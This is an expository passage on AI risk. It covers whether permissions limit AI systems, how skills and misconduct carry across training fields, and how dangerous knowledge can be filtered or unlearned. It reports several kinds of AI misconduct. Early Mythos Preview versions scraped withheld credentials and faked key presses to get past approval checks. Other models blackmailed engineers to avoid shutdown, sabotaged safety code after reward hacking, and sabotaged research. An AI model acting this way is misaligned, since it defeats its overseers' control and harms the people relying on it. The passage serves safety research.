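Permissions protect people only if the system cannot expand them. Mythos Preview did not have permission to manage access controls, but Anthropic concluded in its risk update that limited affordances alone could not rule out any of the routes to harm it studied.

The system card gives reasons for this caution. Early versions of the model searched the memory of running programs for passwords and other credentials, and in several cases obtained some that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. After the software blocked one early version from skipping permission checks, it started a second agent with ordinary permissions and wrote a script that imitated a key press whenever that agent needed a person's approval. In about 0.05% of training episodes, the model tried to get around network restrictions and download material that would shorten its task.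 It succeeded in about 0.01% of all episodes.

A list of what a system is allowed to do may understate its reach, which also includes whatever it is able and inclined to take. This is a serious difficulty for Luuk's formula, which treats control as a separate quantity. When a system breaks into another computer, Luuk counts the gain as an increase in control, but the system's capability made that increase possible. Raising intelligence can therefore also raise control, an effect the formula leaves out.

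How much this matters depends on the quality of the barriers. Many of Mythos Preview's attempts were crude, and further checks stopped some of them. In a harder test, the model found no new way out of a sandbox that testers had configured properly and kept up to date. A well-built barrier could therefore hold a model that routinely got through weak ones. That was in April 2026, but by September OpenAI had concluded that Astra could break into many well-protected systems.

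Luuk recommends barriers that no program can pass by itself, such as a physical key or separate approval from several people. If an agent wanted to change the settings of a power station, for example, two engineers might each have to confirm the change through a channel the agent could not reach, so persuading one of them would not be enough. These barriers cause delays, and Luuk expects commercial pressure to weaken them over time.

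He also considers the possibility that every sufficiently complex system contains a flaw that leads to critical authority, and that a superintelligent AI would always find it. He accepts that restricting control would then ultimately be futile and that alignment would be the only protection left. He doubts that this is true in general, because the AI would also need the access to exploit the flaw and would have to act before anyone responded. Whether it could do so would depend on how people had built the system it was attacking. Even in the worst case, capability alone would not determine whether the AI was safe, because an AI that could escape any restriction might still have no tendency to do so.

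## Whether training in one field stays in that field

Restrictions and good dispositions would matter less if developers could build an AI that was skilled in useful fields but incapable in dangerous ones. Yudkowsky's red-car argument implies that this is very hard. If he is right, training a model in one field should also improve it in fields it never practised, and its scores in different fields should rise together. If useful and dangerous skills have less in common than he thinks, training should improve only the trained field and closely related ones, and models should remain better in some fields than in others.

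Evidence that a model's skills carry over from one field to another does not show whether its conduct does. A model might learn from ordinary programming how to write malicious software without becoming more inclined to write it. Bad habits might also spread from one field to another without any change in skill.

### One factor behind many scores

Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor to explain it. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looks for the same pattern in language models, treating benchmarks as the tests and models as the test-takers. His preliminary results, from 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and 14 benchmarks, show a strong "positive manifold", meaning that models that score high on one benchmark tend to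 score high on the others.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measured how similarly benchmarks rank models. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks rank the models identically, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. The median correlation across 17 benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If skills mostly stayed in their own fields, the correlation across categories should be much lower than the correlation within them.

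Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* goes further with principal component analysis. The method looks for weights w₁, w₂ and so on that make the weighted sum of a model's scores,

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

vary as much as possible from one model to the next. The best such sum captured about half of all the variation in the scores. The main weights were all positive and fairly similar, whether the benchmark tested science, programming or mathematics, so the sum works as a measure of general capability.

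Ilić found a single factor in 2023, but in the same year Burnell and colleagues found three, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The number depends partly on which models and tests the researchers include.

Epoch AI also warns that correlations come out higher when a benchmark covers models released years apart, because such models differ on almost any task. Suppose two old models score 20 and 25 in mathematics and 25 and 20 in chemistry, while two new ones score 80 and 85 in mathematics and 85 and 80 in chemistry. Within each pair, the model that scores higher in mathematics scores lower in chemistry. Across all four models, however, the correlation between the two subjects is 0.99, or 0.6 if we compare only the models' rankings. The correlation is high because the new models are better than the old ones in both subjects, so it doesn't show whether learning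 mathematics helps with chemistry.

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and a developer can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and models improve at everything because customers want everything and developers pay for it. Yudkowsky's argument depends on something like the deep world, because in the contingent world a developer could leave out a dangerous skill by not paying to develop it.

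Training in one field sometimes produces skill in others, but not always. AlphaGo's skill was limited to Go. Later, language models trained only to predict web text outperformed programs that specialists had built for particular language tasks.

Epoch AI found a second, much weaker component in the variation that general capability leaves unexplained. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and doing office tasks but poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models all came from Anthropic, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and this had not also made its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI took this as slight evidence for the contingent world, and saw stronger evidence in the large sums that developers spend on specialised training data.

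Claude has since overcome that weakness in mathematics and has proved some of the field's most famous conjectures. The scores alone are not enough to tell whether it improved because other skills carried over or because Anthropic worked on mathematics directly.

### Experiments with mathematics and games

Researchers can avoid this problem by training a copy of a model in one field and testing it in another. Any difference between the copy and the original model must come from the training.

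Developers mostly use two methods for this kind of further training. In imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked answers written by a person or another model. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and is rewarded for good ones.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared imitation with reinforcement learning in a nearly literal test of the red-car argument. A model looked at four playing cards and had to combine their numbers to make 24. It trained on suits of one colour and was tested on the other. Its success rate on the new colour was about 24% at the start. Further imitation training lowered it to about 14%, while reinforcement learning raised it to about 41%.

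So a network can learn a task in a way that does not carry over even to a new colour. But Yudkowsky was talking about systems that are very good at driving red cars, and a model that fails three times out of four is not very good at its card game. The training method that produced better results on the original task was also the one whose results carried over.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a larger jump in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They compared more than 20 open models that developers had tuned for reasoning, and found that most of those with gains in mathematics had failed to carry them into other fields. Their measure of transfer is

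100 × (relative gain in other fields) / (relative gain in mathematics)

If training raises a model's mathematics score from 40 to 60, a gain of 50%, and its programming score from 50 to 55, a gain of 10%, the transfer is 20. If the programming score falls to 45 instead, the transfer is −20.

The models in that comparison differed in many ways, so Huan and colleagues also trained copies of one model on mathematics alone. The copy trained by reinforcement learning improved in other fields as well, while the copy trained by imitation often lost general abilities. Imitation also changed the model's internal representations much more. This is probably because reinforcement learning works on answers the model already tends to give, and so disrupts less of what it has already learned, whereas imitation trains it to write like someone else.

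Training on games can have a similar effect. In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model on simple games such as Snake. The model then did better on mathematics questions that came with pictures, although its game training had included no equations or worked solutions.

These results support Yudkowsky's view more strongly as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. But the tasks are fairly similar, since Snake and a geometry question both reward careful thinking about positions. None of these experiments tested whether training in mathematics makes a model better at deceiving people. The models had also already been trained on a great deal of text about every subject, so reinforcement learning on Snake may have taught the model to make better use of geometry it had already learned rather than teaching it new geometry.

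### Where Mythos Preview's security skills came from

Anthropic reported that it had not explicitly trained Claude Mythos Preview to find and exploit security flaws. It called these skills "a downstream consequence" of general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and said the same improvements made the model better at both repairing flaws and exploiting them. In Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Logan Graham, who heads the company's team for testing dangerous capabilities, likewise credited the model's reasoning with giving it the skills of an advanced security researcher.

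According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the model found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and would let an attacker crash machines over a network. It also found a chain of bugs in Linux that gave it full control of a computer. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, call its ability to write exploits a "step-change" over earlier leading models. Anthropic's greatest worry in internal tests was that the model could turn flaws into working attack tools and then combine those tools into a complete attack.

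Yudkowsky's argument fits this case very well. A programmer looking for bugs to fix reads code, guesses where it might go wrong and tests the guess. An attacker does the same and then writes a program to exploit the bug. Anthropic could hardly have trained a model to find and fix bugs without also teaching it most of what an attacker needs.

Programming and hacking are closely related skills, so the case is weaker evidence that training carries over between more distant fields, such as protein chemistry and persuasion. Ordinary training text also contains manuals, bug reports and descriptions of past attacks, so a model can learn about security without explicit training in it. Better reasoning may have helped the model use what it had learned from that text.

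Mythos Preview also improved in many fields at once, though by very different amounts:

| Test | Mythos Preview | Best earlier model listed |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting real software flaws (CyberGym) | 83.1% | 66.6% |
| Programming tasks with many steps (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 82% | 75.1% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 94.5% | 94.3% |
| Expert questions in many subjects, with tools (HLE) | 64.7% | 53.1% |
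| Searching very long texts (GraphWalks) | 80% | 38.7% |

The tiny gain in science probably means only that the test left little room for improvement. The score for long texts more than doubled, while the score for programming rose by less than a tenth. A developer who knew only that the new model was generally better could not have predicted which abilities would improve most. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues observe that leading models can answer expert science questions but still struggle to count objects in an image. Most skills improve as general capability rises, but they remain uneven, and a dangerous skill can be well above the average at any one time.

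### Six thousand pieces of bad code

Training in one field can affect a model's conduct more widely than its skill. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that normally behaves well, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security hole. None of the examples mentioned AI, ethics or harming people.

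The researchers then asked the model ordinary questions unrelated to code. In about 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions, it said things like AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%, which is probably a fairer estimate of how broadly the model's behavior had changed.

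Another copy, trained on the same kind of insecure code, did not become broadly misaligned when the requests were changed so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. Both copies had learned to write the same faulty programs, so writing them cannot alone explain the bad conduct elsewhere. The broad misalignment depended on whether the assistant in the examples was deceiving its user.

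In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) also found the effect in models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

Training for useful work can do the same by accident. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement on real tasks where cheating earned rewards. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. When the researchers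 told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated but largely stopped misbehaving in other ways.

These experiments suggest that equally capable systems can differ in safety. The two copies trained on insecure code came from the same model and had learned to write much the same programs, but a user would be far better off querying the one from the security class. The experiments also count against the hope, which Ngo's position might encourage, that training on a narrow task will have only narrow effects on what a system tends to do.

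### Why bad conduct spreads

The leading explanation is that a general model learns to imitate many kinds of people, because people of every kind wrote its training text, and that further training works partly by selecting which of these characters the model plays. Researchers call this the persona selection model.

A simplified calculation shows how a few thousand examples might be enough. Suppose the odds start at 1,000 to 1 that the assistant is a helpful character rather than a malicious one, and that the malicious character is twice as likely to write secretly insecure code. Each example of such code then halves the odds in favour of the helpful character, and after ten examples the malicious one is slightly more likely. If the user asked for insecure code for a class, both characters would supply it, so the examples would not change the odds.

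*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence for this from inside OpenAI's models. The researchers compared a model's internal activity before and after the bad training and identified patterns linked to misaligned characters. One pattern, which they called a "toxic persona", controlled the misalignment most strongly. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour restored the model, which suggests that the bad training had mainly changed which character the model played and had left the helpful one intact.

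In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied individual units in open models, including some models that researchers had deliberately misaligned. They compared each unit before and after the extra training and found that the training had reused functions the units already performed. This fits the idea that the training drew on a character the model already knew.

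Behavior can also pass from one model to another through data that looks harmless. Developers often train a new model to imitate the outputs of an older one, its "teacher". In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied three unwanted traits in Google's Gemini, including confusion about dates and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test. Removing the examples that displayed a trait often failed to keep it out of the new model. For some small groups of prompts, getting the answers from a different teacher removed the date confusion and the blackmail, but dropping the prompts did not. Engels and Nanda list seven possible reasons, including persona selection, and say they still do not know which features of the data carry the traits.

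### Teaching a model to behave well

Anthropic has had mixed results using a little good training to improve a model's conduct everywhere. Such broad improvement might be expected if a little bad training can worsen conduct everywhere.

In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which AI models from several developers, acting as agents in fictional companies, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated the cause and concluded that nothing in Claude's training had rewarded such behaviour. Nearly all of its safety training had consisted of conversations, and this training had not carried over to situations where Claude used tools and acted by itself. In those situations, the model acted the way its original training text suggested an AI in a dramatic story would act. In a variant where the AI had to decide whether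 to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI had a name other than Claude.

The team then tried several kinds of extra training on Sonnet 4, which was originally trained before the blackmail tests became public and so could not recognise them. The table gives average misconduct rates in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount | Misconduct |
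|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with explanations | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The model improved a great deal when it was shown good reasons for the right action, but surprisingly little when it was shown only the action, even thousands of times. The last row is the most important for transfer. In that training, a person faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice in a chat, whereas in the tests the AI faced the dilemma and could act. The model's improvement still matched what it gained from 28 times as much training on cases like the test. It also did better in a broader, automated check of its behavior.

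The quality of the advice was essential. In one step, Claude rewrote each answer to match its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%.

Training on text that was not about Claude's own conversations also worked. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably. A large set of these reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, though few of the stories were related to blackmail, and the benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning. In another experiment, they added descriptions of tools to ordinary chat exercises. The model never needed the tools, but its conduct as an agent improved faster.

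Training directly on the tests carried over much less well. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and it almost never committed blackmail afterwards. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods. A developer who trains on a test therefore leaves the problem in place and can no longer use the test to detect it.

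The persona explanation fits this pattern too. A model that ignores a chance to commit blackmail could be playing a principled character, or one that did not notice the chance. A response that explains why blackmail is wrong is much more likely to come from the principled character, so it is better evidence of which character the model should imitate elsewhere.

In December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, gave a less encouraging account. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This need not contradict the earlier results, because Kutasov and colleagues reported the methods that worked best after many attempts, mostly on small and medium-sized models. They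 also said their tests could not rule out harmful conduct in untested situations.

Events since then support Lindsey's caution. Anthropic said in May that it had used the new methods on every production model since Opus 4.5, and two months later Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four more kinds of failure in leading models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Good conduct can carry over to situations very different from those used in training, but developers cannot yet predict when it will.

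### Systems that begin with one field

Nearly all of this evidence comes from general models that received some extra training. These models had already been trained on text about chemistry, war, fraud and seduction, so giving one of them extra training in mathematics cannot show how a model trained only on mathematics would behave. Persona selection depends even more on the earlier training. GPT-4o could adopt a villain's persona because its training text included thousands of villains, whereas a network trained only on equations would not have learned any such persona.

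The experiments therefore give good reason to distrust a general model tuned for a narrow job, such as a drug-research assistant built on a chat model. They provide little evidence about the system Ngo described, which would be trained narrowly from the start, or about MIRI's hypothetical medical AI, which would never read about people.

Game-playing programs are the closest thing to a test so far. AlphaGo is evidence that an AI can be highly skilled in one field without having general ability. But knowledge of the outside world doesn't help a program win at Go, whereas MIRI expects that wider abilities will eventually help in medicine. Finding out how soon would require training a medical AI from scratch, making it steadily more capable, and testing it along the way for abilities it was never taught.

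## Whether dangerous knowledge can be kept out of a model

The medicine-only AI that MIRI imagines would know nothing about most subjects. Developers of general models want almost the reverse, a model that knows about nearly everything except a few dangerous subjects. To get one, they can try leaving the dangerous material out of the training data (*filtering*), or training the model on everything and then removing the dangerous knowledge (*unlearning*).

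If either method works, two models at almost the same capability level could differ in how much they help someone who asks about a dangerous pathogen. The difference would remain even if the user's prompts got past the safety training, because one model would lack the information.

### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model ignorant of biology that bears on biological weapons. As a stand-in for truly dangerous knowledge, they used a public set of documents and test questions on related but fairly harmless topics. Their filter worked in two stages:

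1. A language model read 24,453 documents on the unwanted topics and listed their key terms. The filter then searched all the training data for those terms. About 92% of documents contained too few of them to need a closer look, and stayed in.
2. A small classifier judged the rest. It had learned from labelled examples to tell the unwanted biology from ordinary biology, and the filter dropped any document it scored above a set limit.

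Because the word search takes so little computing power, the whole process used less than 1% of what training required. A stricter version skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the word search flagged.

The team trained several models from scratch on equal amounts of text, with and without the filter. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge and common sense. On the biology the filter targeted, they did no better than chance in a test that scored each possible answer separately. The test format matters because models can guess well on the standard multiple-choice version, where always picking the longest answer scores 46% and random guessing scores 25%.

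None of these models was capable enough to be dangerous, with or without the filter. But they show that a developer can change a model's ability in one area without lowering its overall capability level.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a more modest result from Anthropic. Anthropic removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data, and the model's score on a multiple-choice test fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so filtering cut the model's margin over chance by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Some of the remaining margin may have come from educated guessing, which no filter would remove.

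The same experiment shows how hard it is to choose a filter. One classifier best recognised the harmful documents that the researchers had generated as a test. When they added it as a second check on the real training data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than a model trained on unfiltered data.

Dangerous material often sits inside harmless documents. An article about farming may contain two sentences on food poisoning, and a filter that works on whole documents has to keep or drop all of it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed only the relevant words and phrases. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve biology. After they filtered whole documents, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with a thirtieth of the computing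 power, and filtering words and phrases instead lowered that fraction to a seven-thousandth.

A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject even when material on that subject was filtered from its training data, but the filtering method matters. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained on data with medical words and phrases removed refused new medical questions about twice as often as the model trained on unfiltered data, and still answered ordinary ones. The model trained on data with whole medical documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

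Much less is known about commercial models. OpenAI said it had filtered the training data of a model it released in 2025, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found filtering ineffective in that model. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal data and sexual content, and leaves filters tailored to individual harms for future models.

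### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Filters make mistakes in both directions. To catch 98% of hazardous documents, the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* had to flag so many that more than half of them were harmless. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried a method that tolerates more errors. They let the model read everything but steered the unwanted knowledge into a small part of the network, which they could then delete. They tested it by training a model on Wikipedia and removing biology:

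1. Before training, they reserved a small part of each layer for biology.
2. When the model read an article labelled as biology, training changed only the reserved part.
3. For some of the other articles, they switched the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learned to work without it.
4. The remaining articles, which might contain some unlabelled biology, trained the whole network as usual.
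5. After training, they set every weight in the reserved part to zero.

The method tolerates missed labels because the reserved part soon becomes the part of the network best suited to biology, so training on unlabelled biology mostly changes that part too. In a smaller test, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a bilingual model and deliberately left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from about a million tokens.

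*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. Because each of the four modules can be on or off, a single training run produces sixteen versions of the model. A virologist could use a version with the virology module while the public used one without it. These versions would differ in the knowledge they contain, whereas Anthropic's Fable and Mythos differ in their safeguards.

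When every document had a correct label, taking out the modules removed knowledge about as well as filtering did. When half the labels were missing, it worked much better. The model without its modules was then as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while a filtered model was as good as one 85% of the way through. Both figures are high partly because they measure how well a model predicts text, much of which depends on a general command of language.

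### Unlearning

Filtering and removable modules both require a developer to plan ahead. Unlearning starts with a finished model, so it takes far less compute to try. A common method, representation misdirection, uses one set of texts on the unwanted subject and another on other subjects. It adjusts the model's weights until the internal activity produced by the unwanted texts is close to random noise, while the activity produced by the other texts stays nearly the same. *Circuit breaking*, which O'Brien and colleagues compared with their filter, also scrambles the activity that unwanted texts produce.

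Unlearning does about as well as filtering when the model is tested straight afterwards. Circuit breaking did slightly better than the filter on multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on the harder test, and neither reduced general ability much. The two methods differ far more after someone trains the model further.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined the approaches. They filtered out medical documents, then used some of them once every fifty training steps to make the model worse at predicting medical text. The table compares this with the other experiments. Its last column shows how much retraining on the missing subject each model needed to regain the knowledge, relative to a model that had undergone unlearning.

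| Study | Largest model (parameters) | Material removed or confined | Effect on the target subject | Effect on other abilities | Retraining needed, relative to unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | About 8% of documents | Chance level on the harder test | None found | More than 10 times |
| Chen and colleagues | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | A third of the margin over chance lost | None significant | Not tested |
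| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medical words and phrases | Near chance on two medical exams | Slight loss in biology | 13 times (1.5 times for whole documents) |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology, about 4% of the text | Worse at biology than filtered models | 5–6% more computing for the same general ability | 7 times |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | Four subjects, about 1% of the text | Close to filtering | Small | Regained much less from a fixed amount |
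| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | 20% of the text | Worse at medicine than a filtered model | Slight loss, mostly in biology | 14 times |

Unlearning probably leaves most of the knowledge in the network and only blocks the model's use of it, so a little further training can restore access. A model that was never trained on the material would have to learn it from scratch.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from retraining on text unrelated to biological weapons. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on ordinary Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models showed no more knowledge of the subject than before. The articles could hardly have supplied the relevant biology, so the models with circuit breaking must still have contained it.

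A test taken before any retraining can therefore be badly misleading. In one of Glarou and Jaggi's comparisons, the unlearned model did worst on medical questions, so it looked the safest. It regained its medical knowledge with about a tenth of the retraining that their own method required.

Teaching a model falsehoods did not work either. O'Brien and colleagues had another AI rewrite the biology documents with false information and added the rewritten versions to the training data. This often raised the filtered models' test scores, perhaps because the false documents still taught them what such questions and answers tend to look like.

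### Working out what is missing

A capable model might fill a gap in its knowledge by reasoning from what it has read. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English web pages, picked up some French from sentences quoted in them. A better filter could have removed those sentences, but inference from harmless material is harder to prevent. Casper and colleagues point to studies in which language models pieced together general knowledge from separate items in their training data. They consider it an open question whether a model could gain dangerous abilities this way from documents that passed a filter.

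So far, experiments have found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, the opposite of what we would expect if larger models were better at filling gaps. The effect grew with model size up to 1.8 billion parameters in Rathi and Radford's tests and up to 5 billion in those of Roland and colleagues. Roland and colleagues suggest that when a small model improves at virology, it is mostly improving at language in general, which it can learn from any text. A larger model has already learned the language and improves by learning facts about viruses, which the filtered text does not supply.

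Even a 5-billion-parameter model is small, though, and none of these models could reason nearly as well as a leading one. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that the trend might reverse in models that can learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses. But they argue that such a model would have to reason at length about the dangerous subject before it could help anyone, which would give a monitor more chances to notice. This argument is good only as long as models write out their reasoning where a monitor can read it.

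### Search and documents

Users can give a model the missing information more easily than the model can work it out. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about research papers on the unwanted topics and let their models read each paper's abstract before answering. The filtered models then did well. Models with circuit breaking did badly even when the abstract gave them the answer, so using both methods together can make sense. All the defences failed when the researchers both supplied documents and retrained the models.

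The researchers think a model adds little when the information is easy to find, because the user could have searched for it. That is true of a simple fact, but less so of a difficult paper, which a novice may find and still need help to understand and apply. A filtered model with strong general skills could give that help. The objection is therefore most serious for agents with internet access, and for subjects on which the dangerous material is already public.

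A developer that controls access to its model can make some use of this weakness. It could keep the dangerous knowledge in a separate database and let the model consult it only when working for approved users, such as vaccine researchers.

### Retraining by the owner of the weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can train the model further, and Casper and colleagues accept that enough retraining will undo any safeguard. The amount needed varies enormously between experiments. Glarou and Jaggi found that a filtered model caught up with an unfiltered one after reading about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel. Their own method raised this to about 2 million. Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia model needed 92 million tokens, about two-thirds of all the biology in the original training data. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 300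 million.

The tests probably explain part of the difference. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, and their unfiltered model had learned medicine mainly from educational web pages. A little training on papers would have helped any model catch up. O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of particular facts, which a model can learn only from documents that contain them.

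Even retraining on 300 million tokens took only about 17 hours on two chips, and anyone who could do that could continue for longer at little extra cost. O'Brien and colleagues think collecting the documents would be harder. The harmless stand-in set they used, with its test questions, had cost its makers more than $200,000, and a dangerous set would require experts who knew what to include. They admit that nobody has measured how good such a collection would have to be.

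The work of assembling the documents and retraining the model should most deter novices, who also stand to gain most from a knowledgeable model. An expert team could assemble the documents but would have less need of the model's help. However, a single group could do this work and publish the retrained model for novices to download. Casper and colleagues report that people have already shared thousands of open models that they retrained to remove safeguards.

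Retraining is less of a threat if the developer keeps the weights private, because outsiders would have to steal them or use a retraining service that the developer offers and can monitor. Filtering then adds to the inability argument, because a model that still can't answer dangerous questions after heavy retraining probably lacks the knowledge rather than just failing to show it.

### Missing facts and missing reasoning

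Nearly all the successes so far concern factual knowledge of a broad subject. Filtering has worked less well on behaviour. When other researchers removed rude and hateful text from training data, some of the resulting models were easier to trick into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a precise scientific fact appears in only a few documents, so a filter can find them all, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be rude. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering seems to limit broad domains of knowledge better than narrower behaviours. Removable parts may be more promising for behaviour. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies that method to reinforcement learning in a model with 8 billion parameters.

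Reasoning ability is a different problem because it does not come from any one set of documents. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier looks for text about medicine, which is not quite the same as text that makes a model better at medicine. For example, a statistics course that never mentions a disease may still help a model interpret a drug trial. The test questions in *Deep Ignorance* measure what a model knows, not whether it could plan an experiment or find out why one had failed.

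Filtering training data protects best when an attacker lacks a fact that somebody had to discover by experiment. Even a very intelligent model may not be able to work out by reasoning alone how a particular virus behaved in a particular laboratory. Filtering protects least when the dangerous task uses the same reasoning as the work that customers pay for. Casper and colleagues name hacking as a case where nobody knows whether filtering can help. A developer could delete every hacking manual from the training data and still produce a model that, like Claude Mythos Preview, finds security flaws because it is good at programming.

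## Whether a capability limit can be measured and kept

A developer who deletes every hacking manual from the training data still has to find out whether the resulting model can hack. The inability argument depends on an upper limit, meaning the most the model could do for anyone who gets hold of it, but a test gives only a lower limit. Success shows that a model has an ability, but failure may only mean that the tester worded the task badly, allowed too little time or left out a tool. Even a correct upper limit applies only to the system as tested, and people keep changing systems afterwards.

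### What a failed test shows

The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what a model does in a test and the most that anyone could get it to do. It can be large. In early 2025, Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* predicted that at the start of 2026 an agent with ordinary software around the model would solve 54% of a set of programming tasks, while one with the best available prompts, tools and supporting software would solve 87%. If both predictions were right, a company with a 70% threshold would have reached opposite conclusions depending on which agent it tested.

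A refusal can also look like inability, because a model that declines to answer a question about toxins gets the same score as one that doesn't know the answer. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a commentary on Anthropic's 2024 release of that model, warned that outside evaluators with shallow access might miss a dangerous ability that users might later find with more time and newer techniques. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let its outside testers turn the safety filters down or off.

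Testers can get closer to the upper limit by simulating the harm rather than testing the knowledge behind it. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes a "threat simulation" in which novices attempt a core sequence of steps from, for example, a biological attack. Only some of them have access to the model, and the difference in success rates between the two groups shows how much it helped. The trial with 153 novices was close to this design. Such trials are slow, though, and provide little evidence about more skilled users or later models.

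Weak models were easier for developers to assess. A low score on a virology exam was good evidence of safety, because a model that fails one is unlikely to be much help to someone making a virus. A high score is not equally good evidence of danger, and models now get high scores on most exams. On MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice test, scores rose from 32.4% for GPT-2 to 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting the results.

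*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that this shortage undermines the companies' safety policies, which justify releasing a model partly by putting an upper bound on its risk. It suggests testing models on unsolved problems. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) also reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

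When exams can no longer measure a model's limits, developers can still run tests like Anthropic's biology trials of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which expert teams used the model on demanding projects, including one on viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the company's higher biological threshold.

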